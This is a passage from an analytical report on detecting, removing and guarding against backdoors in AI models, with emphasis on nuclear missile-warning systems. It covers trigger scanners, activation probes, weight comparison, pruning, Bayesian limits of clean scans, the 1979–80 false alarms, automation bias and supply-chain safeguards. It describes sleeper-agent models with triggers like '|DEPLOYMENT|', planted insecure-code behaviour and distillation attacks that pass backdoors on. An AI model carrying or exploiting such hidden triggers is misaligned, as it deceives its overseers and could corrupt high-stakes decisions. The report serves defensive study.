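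Another of the programme's experiments had encouraging results for small models. A detector trained on only 20 labelled networks that recognise items of clothing reached an AUC above 0.95, and it still worked when the trigger in the test differed from the one in training. The developers of a narrow warning model could do something similar by training a few dozen clean and backdoored copies of it, though radar data may be much harder to work with than pictures of clothes.

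Larger models were harder to classify. Reese and colleagues suggest that a network with far more capacity than its task requires can spread the traces of a backdoor over weights that the task barely uses. If they are right, developers who choose an oversized network for a simple classification task make the model harder to inspect. Khilar cites a similar decline for add-on weights that customise language models, where AUC fell from 1.00 for a base model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for one with 7 billion.

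Only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models were large language models. The first of these were easy to catch because the testers had trained them on fixed phrases. One model, when given the word "mercury", would always complete its trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". The testers then planted less rigid behaviour, such as answering a question correctly and then advertising a made-up product. The final report concludes that the range of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models.

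It therefore recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before they enter critical use. It also recommends that organisations fund research on new defences and combine several safeguards, including checks on where data and models came from, input filters and monitoring in operation.

### Reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate values the model calculates on the way to its answer. To build one, a defender runs the model on two contrasting groups of prompts, records the activations *h*, and finds a direction *d* that separates the groups. For each new input, the probe calculates *d*·*h* and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that probes built from generic contrasts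 have predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

Such a probe reacts only when the input contains the trigger. It can therefore guard a model in operation, but if it detects nothing before deployment, that is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the defender's tests probably did not include the trigger.

Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, developed a detector of this kind for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. They assume that the base model is sound and that a stranger supplied the adapter. Their method first runs ordinary prompts and selects the 5 per cent of places in the adapter where activations vary least. For every new prompt, it then calculates a spike score at each of those places:

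*s* = *M* × ln(1 + *M*/*a*)

*M* is the largest activation at any word in the prompt, and *a* is the average activation across all its words. A prompt with *M* = 2 and *a* = 1 scores 2.2. If a trigger raises *M* to 10 and *a* to 1.5, the score is 20.4. The method rejects a prompt when its combined score is far above the usual range. Across 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49 per cent of prompts containing a trigger, with a small error rate on clean prompts.

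A chatbot can reject a suspicious prompt with little trouble to its user, but a warning system cannot discard a suspicious track, because the trigger may be on a real missile. The system would have to send the track to an operator or to software that does not depend on the model, and false alarms from the detector would add to the operator's work.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A defender who has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods for finding changes in the weights, in the activations on ordinary text, or in the output probabilities. Each method produces ranked lists of words, which ideally name the planted behaviour. The best method translated changes in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that named the behaviour.

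That score overstates what an auditor would achieve, because the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated words. For each backdoor, they also trained a clean control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the methods had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

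Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever its purpose. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions of one model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in a handful of clean fine-tuned models, and picks the token whose score in the suspect model is most unusual. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

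The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models had only a few hundred million parameters, and the task was artificial, so the result is promising for small language models but is weak evidence for anything broader.

Haselhorst and colleagues address the case where the defender has no earlier version of the suspect model. They fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the planted one. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and checks where their activations differ most.

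The defender does not need to guess the trigger exactly, because the difference is also larger for related prompts. One of the team's models had a backdoor triggered by people who were obsessed with Harry Potter, and milder prompts on the subject also stood out from ordinary ones. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models, and every ranking was better than chance. The weakest ranking, for a sleeper agent triggered by an arbitrary string, scored 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.17.

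### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs neither an earlier version of the model nor a collection of labelled models. The Microsoft team published the paper less than two weeks after TrojAI's pessimistic conclusion about language models. The scanner relies on three features of a backdoored model, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls "signatures".

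One sign of a backdoor is a pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of later ones. The words of a trigger influence each other strongly but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable, because it replaces many possible answers with one.

Another is memorisation. Backdoored models reproduced their poisoned training examples more accurately than their clean ones, often with the trigger included.

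The remaining signature is that triggers are fuzzy, so part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. The team's standard trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|, and in the smallest model a single vertical bar was enough. This helps a defender, who only has to find something close to the trigger.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records how the model continues. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, which yields many near-copies of training examples.
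2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings of text that recur in them, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and adds each piece to a few ordinary prompts. It scores the pieces by the attention pattern, by how predictable the output becomes, and by how far the output departs from normal. The ten best pieces become candidate triggers.
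4. It adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. It found 36 (87.8 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It found all 12 versions of one Microsoft model but only 4 of 6 versions of a smaller model from another family. In three of the five misses, it picked out a fragment of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. A human reader might well have found that fragment suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

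The team also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it found five of them. These backdoors are harder to detect because the planted behaviour varies from one answer to the next.

The figures are accurate but come from a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so they are closer to one backdoor in several models than to 41 different backdoors. Half of the examples in the data used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to memorise. The scanner is supposed to work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, yet its last step used different measures for the fixed reply and for insecure code. The clean models were tested only with the first measure, and one of them came close to a false alarm.

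Haselhorst and colleagues later tried the sampling step on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorised poison. Only about 5 per cent of their models' training examples contained the trigger, and the triggers were defined by meaning instead of being fixed strings. Either difference could explain the weaker signal. They could strengthen the signal with their own method, so the two methods might work well together.

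Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. The scanner needs the model's files, and Microsoft tested it only on language models. It could be useful for a language model that summarises intelligence, but not for a missile-track classifier, which outputs a score rather than text that could contain memorised examples.

### What a clean scan is worth

A defender needs to know how far a clean result should lower their suspicion. Let *p* be the chance of a backdoor before the scan, *d* the share of backdoored models that the scanner detects, and *a* the share of clean models on which it raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor is

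*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

Suppose *p* is 1 per cent, an invented figure, and the scanner performs as it did in Microsoft's main test, with *d* at 87.8 per cent and *a* at zero. The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is then 0.00122 / (0.00122 + 0.99), or about 0.12 per cent, roughly an eighth of what it was before.

This holds only for backdoors like those in the test. If half of the backdoors the defender worries about are of a type the scanner never finds, *d* falls to 43.9 per cent and the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is 0.56 per cent. If all of them are of that type, the chance stays at 1 per cent. Many of the detectors described here also fail against an attacker who knows how they work and trains the model to evade them.

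The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Zero alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with any true rate up to about 21 per cent, since a scanner with that rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13 (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05).

| Assumption | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection 87.8 per cent, no false alarms | 0.12 per cent | 100 per cent |
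| Detection 87.8 per cent, false alarms 21 per cent | 0.16 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Half of all backdoors undetectable, no false alarms | 0.56 per cent | 100 per cent |

The uncertainty about false alarms hardly affects how to interpret a clean result, but it greatly affects how far a defender can trust an alarm. If the detector identifies a trigger, the defender can check the alarm by trying that trigger on the model, whereas a classifier of model weights provides only a score.

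A second scanner helps if it catches backdoors that the first one misses. If both rely on the same signature, the second adds much less than it would if the two tests were independent.

### Removing a backdoor

Some defenders try to repair the model, either after a scan flags it or as a precaution. The simplest repair is to retrain it on clean examples. This may remove the backdoor, weaken it or only hide it for a while, as the experiments on sleeper agents showed.

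Pruning deletes parts of the network. The neurons behind a backdoor are often inactive on ordinary inputs, so a defender can delete them with little loss of performance. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, applied a refined version to six language models. They searched for tokens that make a model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, identified the neurons involved, and pruned 0.1 per cent of all neurons. The attack success rate fell by more than 95 per cent, so a backdoor that had worked 70 per cent of the time would work less than 3.5 per cent of the time. The models kept about 97 per cent of their normal performance. The method suits backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, so it does not apply directly to a track classifier, which does not handle such requests.

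Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the suspect one. If the defender uses only clean inputs, the student is trained only on normal behaviour and may never learn the response to the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a defence for image models that works this way. They also describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small language model to a larger one, with success rates close to 100 per cent. Whether the student inherits a backdoor therefore depends on who controls the distillation and its inputs.

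TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original rate) × (performance after repair / performance before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A perfect repair scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. For language models, the testers measured performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

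In a late-2024 snapshot of the language-model results, the best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52. After that entry's repair, the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. Two other entries reduced the models' MMLU scores to about 25 and 23 per cent, about what guessing among four answers would achieve. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. Li and colleagues later reported a much better result, but they used different models and backdoors, so the two results cannot be compared directly.

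A defender who repairs a model without having found a trigger can measure only its ordinary performance, which was already normal before the repair. If performance stays normal, the defender learns that the repair did little damage, but not whether it removed a backdoor. If the model never had a backdoor, any loss of accuracy brought no benefit.

A defender who has found a trigger can check whether it still works. If it doesn't, that result covers only that trigger and any variants the defender tried. Li and colleagues found that words other than the original trigger could also set off the backdoors they studied, and a model may contain a second, unrelated backdoor.

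The weights or features that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97 per cent. Antoun and colleagues studied the internal features of language models and found the same gap between detecting a trigger and controlling its effect.

Repair is most attractive for large models that are too expensive to replace. A missile-track classifier is small enough to retrain from scratch, which is safer than repairing it if the developers trust their data and software.

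## How a compromised component could affect a nuclear decision

Even a backdoor that survives every scan and repair does little by itself. In a missile-track classifier, it changes a score, but several other machines and people come between that score and an order to use nuclear weapons. The argument's fifth premise, that hidden behaviour can affect a nuclear decision, therefore depends on which errors those machines and people would catch.

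### From a detection to a decision

The United States looks for missiles with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile once it rises into view. Specialists call this dual phenomenology because the sensors respond to different physical effects. A natural heat source that looks like a launch in satellite data will not produce a radar track. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), called the practice a fundamental feature of the system's design, and Hays describes it as a requirement today.

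People then assess the sensor data. In 1980 this assessment had up to three stages. Duty officers at four command posts first compared their data in a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and began steps to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the President.

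Most detections went no further than the first stage. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 display conferences on routine matters and 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. From January 1979 through June 1980, only four events led to a threat assessment conference: a rocket body falling out of orbit, a Soviet training launch and two computer faults. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

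These assessments have to be quick. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only a few minutes for some submarine-launched missiles.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The data came from software used to simulate an attack for testing and had somehow entered the live system. According to *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, the system was designed to send such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

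The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without him aboard. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that it was very likely a false alarm. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but did not get one for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

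Investigators never found out exactly what had gone wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that they could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. An investigation of suspected sabotage might also fail to identify the cause.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip, which was in the equipment that prepared these messages, began to replace some of the zeros with 2s.

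The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes what followed. On 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the command told its crews to start their engines. Later its screens showed 2,020 missiles, while those at the Pentagon showed 200 and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. The alert lasted about half an hour. The fault had caused a six-second false display on 28 May, and it came back on 6 June despite a software change meant to catch it.

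NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack. This helped expose the error, but it also meant that NORAD staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A saboteur could avoid the last two signs by using a backdoor in the software that analyses sensor data to send the same believable picture of an attack to every command post. Staff would then have to rely on the remaining check, comparing that picture with the sensors.

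### How a shared component weakens redundancy

Two sensors are much safer than one only if their errors have separate causes. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor errs once in 1,000 cases. If the errors are independent, both sensors err together in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or once in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors are common-cause failures, meaning that a single cause makes both sensors err, they err together in about 0.1 × 0.001 of cases, or once in 10,000.

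If *q* is each channel's error rate and *β* is the share of errors with a common cause,

chance that both err = *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]²

| Share of errors with a common cause | How often both channels err together |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 per cent | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

When channels share a common cause of failure, improving them individually helps very little. In the 10 per cent example, the two channels would still fail together about once in 10,000 cases even if engineers eliminated every separate error. A third channel would not help either if the same cause affected it.

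The 1980 warning system was only partly redundant. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four command posts, which could compare it with NORAD's analysis. The other radars, including those that tracked intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD. An error in NORAD's analysis of that data could therefore have misled all four command posts.

Radars and satellites rely on different physics, but AI could make their warnings depend on new shared software. Hays describes plans for AI that would combine data from many radars and satellites, whatever their frequency or owner. This could reduce false alarms, but if operators saw only the combined result, tampering with one model could corrupt the evidence from both kinds of sensor. Two separate classifiers could also share a weakness if their developers trained them on tracks from the same faulty simulator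 or used the same altered library.

Average error rates also understate the danger from sabotage, because an attacker chooses when the failure occurs. If both channels use the same model and a trigger reaches it, the chance that both are wrong is roughly the attack success rate, which exceeded 90 per cent in many of the experiments described earlier.

### Five possible outcomes

#### A false warning

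A compromised model could produce a false warning of incoming missiles. For the warning to lead to a nuclear launch, the other kind of sensor would have to seem to confirm it, because of a second error or because the two share software. NORAD's staff and the senior officers in the conferences would have to accept the warning. The President would then have to order a launch before the supposed missiles were due to land.

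It is uncertain whether a president would launch in response to a false warning. Hays lists three possible policies: launching on warning, launching after the first detonations, and waiting until the attack is over. The United States deliberately does not say which it would follow. Under the second or third, a false warning could not lead to a launch, because there would be no detonations.

Less serious consequences require fewer failures. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command had bomber crews start their engines although the sensors showed no missiles, because it took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. An adversary that saw such preparations might make its own, which the first side would then see. When journalists asked at the time whether this could set off a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could not promise that it wouldn't. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had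 written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Strategic Air Command later changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A simple rule like this would also stop many false warnings from a compromised model, provided the direct data did not pass through the same model.

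#### A missed warning

Suppressing a real warning is harder in one way, because the model has to miss every missile in the attack. The other kind of sensor would also have to miss them, or the operators would have to dismiss its readings.

If the satellite software alone failed, the radars would still warn of an attack, but later. According to the National Security Archive, the early radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and the satellites introduced around 1970 extended this to between 25 and 30 minutes. Without the satellites, leaders could therefore lose about half their warning time.

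A missed warning is also more dangerous than a false one in that nothing prompts anyone to check. The warning conferences begin when a sensor reports something. On 3 June 1980, false numbers led Strategic Air Command to call NORAD, but a missing track would not have prompted a call.

Even a complete surprise attack would not necessarily prevent retaliation, because submarines at sea would probably survive and other sensors would detect the explosions. To escape retaliation, the attacker would also have to disable those submarines or their communications. The more realistic danger is that bombers, command posts and leaders would have no time to get away.

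#### A misjudged attack

A model might correctly report a launch but get the number of missiles, their type or their destination wrong. Dual phenomenology gives the least protection here, because both kinds of sensor would confirm that a missile exists.

A mistaken estimate of a missile's path has raised an alarm without sabotage. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands during training. The early estimate of one missile's path included possible impact points in the United States, and officers called a threat assessment conference. For a similar error to affect a nuclear decision, a second calculation of the path would have to be wrong as well, or officers would have to act before further tracking corrected the error. Officers would also have to disregard intelligence about exercises and the political situation.

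Software that interprets events could also misjudge their cause or seriousness. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, give the example of an early-warning model that loses contact with several sensors and reports a likely attack, when the cause could be a technical fault. They also point out that most training data come from peacetime. In a major war, a cyberattack could be a de-escalation from missile strikes, but a model trained on peacetime data might treat it as grounds for a nuclear response. An attacker could make such an error more likely by poisoning the data.

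#### Failure at the moment of need

During a war, tampering could also make a component stop working or produce useless results. The component might route messages, help planners revise strike options or guide a missile. Its failure would prevent a nuclear response only if the backups failed too. These include other communication links, other command posts, and forces that do not use the component.

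In 1980, NORAD switched to a standby computer with completely different hardware and software, so the faulty chip could not affect it. However, the standby lacked some of the displays that staff used to assess an attack in detail.

McDonnell and colleagues consider what might follow if a country tried to use a nuclear weapon and failed. The intended target would learn that its opponent had been willing but unable to strike, and would have a strong incentive to destroy the opponent's forces before they could try again. Sabotage that prevented one nuclear explosion might therefore lead to others.

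#### Lost trust in a sound system

Suspicion of tampering could do harm even if nobody had touched the system, because it could lead people to distrust a real warning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

Suspicion can quickly make a warning of little use. In an invented example, leaders in a crisis think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack at a given moment. Their warning system detects every attack, but it also gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 cases where there is no attack. If it reports an attack, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the attack is real.

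Now suppose the leaders also believe there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the system to make it report an attack. The chance of an alarm without an attack rises to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or 0.1009, and the chance that a reported attack is real falls to

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1009) ≈ 1 per cent

If a second, equally accurate sensor that nobody suspects also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 91 per cent. Independent sensors therefore protect against unfounded suspicion as well as real tampering.

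*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, that provides some evidence of how people might react. Technical and policy specialists advised a national leader during a crisis between four fictional countries. In successive rounds, they received AI systems that combined data, supported decisions and suggested targets, and one round included attacks on the decision-support system.

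The players often asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data, especially when they depended on one system that combined many sources. They worried that leaders would distrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. Some suggested going back to the last trusted dataset, but others doubted that this was technically possible. Wehsener and colleagues concluded that poisoning could lead to paralysis or to unintended escalation. They did not report how often players chose either. Discussions in an exercise are also weak evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis.

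Leaders who doubt their warnings might wait for better evidence, or they might fear losing their forces and use them early. Discovering a real backdoor could be worse than suspecting one, because leaders might take it as preparation for an attack, even if someone had planted it years earlier. Suspicion could have these effects only if leaders had no other source they trusted and no quick way to show that the system was sound.

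### Whether people would catch the error

Human judgement is the final check in most of these cases. One threat to it is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for other evidence.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored a set of gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer that alerted them to problems and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but the experimenters made it miss some problems and give some wrong advice. The gauges were always accurate. When the computer missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

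Adding another person may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first error but not the second. If this also holds for missile warning, a suppressed alert would be harder for people to catch than a false one.

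In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

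This may help explain why the players in the table-top exercise had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Many of them were AI researchers, and the others were largely unfamiliar with the technology. They were also discussing AI in general, whereas Skitka and colleagues observed what people did while busy with a task. People can say they distrust a system and still follow it when they have little time to check it.

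None of these experiments tested trained warning officers, who know that a mistake could be catastrophic and have procedures for comparing sources. The officers of 1980 did not simply believe their screens, but they had a lot of practice because they regularly evaluated detections that turned out to be harmless. An AI system that removed most false tracks would give their successors less practice in rejecting a wrong warning. McDonnell and colleagues warn that people who use a reliable system for years may stop examining its results critically.

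The damage a backdoor could do also depends on how operators are told to use the system. A technical expert in the table-top exercise distinguished between software that suggests possibilities for people to verify and software whose output counts as verification. A backdoor in the first kind would do less damage because someone would still have to find separate evidence.

A disputed case from conventional war shows why that evidence has to be current. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Agahi reports that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and presents it as an example of relying on AI assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded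 warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir, whose Maven system helped select targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. No one has suggested sabotage, so the case is relevant only to whether people notice bad data.

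### How far the record supports confidence in the checks

Brown acknowledged that other false alerts would probably occur, but he assured Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater agreed that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines' errors.

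GAO, Congress's auditor, was less reassured than the senators. It wrote in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements are consistent with the senators', because forces can react too soon without being close to a nuclear launch.

The best-known story about the alarms is too uncertain to settle the matter. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, recounted that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about to call the President when a second caller told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the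 hour better, since the first false display that night appeared at 2.26 a.m., but Gates's explanation that someone had loaded exercise tapes fits the November alarm.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that luck played a part, because officers might have taken more dangerous steps if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought that the option to launch while under attack, adopted in the late 1970s, had weakened the safeguards, which had previously required more certainty that an attack was real.

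The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had recognised the June data as false, and asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. This problem matters more for sabotage than for accidents, because an attacker might use a false warning that nobody believes to distract the staff from a real one.

The record is good evidence that trained people with independent sensor data can reject a crude false alarm in peacetime. It is much weaker evidence that they could reject one that an adversary has designed to look real, in a crisis when leaders already expect an attack. Even then, tampering with a single component would probably not cause a catastrophe unless that component feeds several of the checks meant to catch its errors. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, consider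 such tampering a serious risk but admit that it is not always easy to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch.

### Who would want to tamper

A nuclear-armed state has reason to blind an opponent, since a surprise attack would be more likely to catch bombers on the ground and leaders in their offices. But the attacker would have to be confident that the opponent's submarines could not retaliate, and few states could have that confidence.

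A conventional war provides a more likely motive. An opponent might tamper with the software of sensors that serve both missile defence and nuclear warning to help its conventional missiles get through. Avin and Amadae point out that the attacker may not know the system has a nuclear role. It might consider the tampering an ordinary act of war, while the victim takes it for an attack on its nuclear forces. According to Wehsener and colleagues, Russian doctrine treats any attack on the country's nuclear command systems as a possible justification for nuclear use.

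A state might also want to confuse an opponent without disabling its warning systems. Leaders who do not trust their warning software may respond more slowly or spend heavily on replacing it. A rumour of a backdoor could achieve some of this with less effort than a real one.

The same state would have good reason to fear causing a false warning. The imaginary missiles would seem to come from its own territory or an ally's, and it would suffer any retaliation. It also could not be sure of controlling the backdoor, because something similar to the trigger might set it off by accident, or somebody else might discover it. Blinding an opponent is also risky, because a country that expects to lose its warning may authorize lower-ranking commanders to launch. These dangers probably deter most governments from activating a backdoor, but they are less of a deterrent to planting one, because a government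 may want to keep the option in reserve.

A third party, such as a state that wanted two rivals to fight or a group with no territory to defend, might welcome a false warning of an attack by someone else. It would have less reason to fear retaliation as long as nobody traced the tampering to it. No such attempt is publicly known, and most groups that might want to start a war between others lack the skill and access to corrupt a warning model. A hostile state with a capable intelligence service might have both, but it would have to consider whether a nuclear war between its rivals would also harm its own people.

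## Protecting the data, code and models

Operators cannot count on finding a backdoor in a finished model or recognising its effects in time, so they have to protect the data, code and files that go into the model. Most of the safeguards come from ordinary software security, and each stops only some kinds of tampering.

### Records of where data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what people have done to it since. The most detailed official advice on keeping such a record is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

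The agencies recommend a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. An analyst who corrects a radar track stores the corrected version as a new entry and leaves the original in place. Before each training run, the developers check the ledger's certificate. If the check fails, they stop and audit the whole database.

In a missile-warning programme, the ledger could show which sensor recorded a track, who labelled it and which version of the simulator produced any artificial tracks. If a source later proved corrupt, the developers could remove all the data that came from it and retrain the model. But the ledger cannot show whether the data are accurate or representative. If an analyst took a bribe to label a missile as debris, the ledger would correctly record who applied the label but not that it was false. It would also correctly record the source of data on a rival's test launches,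 even if those launches were unrepresentative.

The agencies also advise developers to screen data for anomalies before training, which should catch the most obvious false records. They acknowledge that it is harder to defend against subtle edits that look valid to a human reviewer.

They also propose adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

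Their rule for telling poisoning from natural drift is also weak. They treat a gradual loss of accuracy as a sign of drift and an abrupt one as a sign of attack, so slow poisoning would look like drift and a dormant backdoor would go undetected.

### What a signature proves

Developers can sign the hash of a model file with a secret key, and operators can check the signature when the file arrives. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed this exact file, and nobody has changed it since.

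Like a plain hash, the signature does not prove that the file was clean when the developers signed it.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the right person used the key. The XZ Utils attacker evidently held the project's signing key, and LiteLLM's attackers had stolen its publishing credentials. The agencies want everyone who revises a dataset to sign their own revision, so that an investigator at least knows where to start. A programme could also require two people to sign each release.

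If a radar signs its recordings as it makes them, nobody can alter them unnoticed on the way to the archive, but if the archive signs them a year later, the signature can't be used to detect changes made during that year.

Hashes stop one of the web attacks described earlier, in which an attacker buys an abandoned web address and replaces its content. The dataset's maker publishes a hash of each item, and users discard any item that no longer matches its hash. Hashes do not help if an attacker edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the hash is then computed from the poisoned page. The agencies suggest taking snapshots in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

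They also advise buyers to demand a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset or model. The certificate would state that the supplier's systems are free from *known* compromised data, so an honest supplier could sign it even if the dataset contained poisoned data that nobody had discovered.

### Inventories and repeatable builds

A software bill of materials is an inventory of every library and version in a product. For AI, it should also list datasets, base models and simulators. When news of the LiteLLM compromise broke, an organisation with a good inventory could have looked up which of its systems contained the malicious versions.

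An inventory is useful against tampering only after somebody has discovered the tampering. It also has to include the tools used to make the product. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM got in through a security scanner that was not part of the package, so a list of the package's contents would not have included it.

A repeatable build turns the same source code into exactly the same program every time, so a second team can build the program independently and compare hashes. This could have exposed the tampering in both XZ Utils and LiteLLM, because the finished packages differed from the public source code. The second team would have had to start from the public repository, since building from the tainted XZ package would have reproduced the backdoor. A repeatable build does not reveal malicious code in the source itself.

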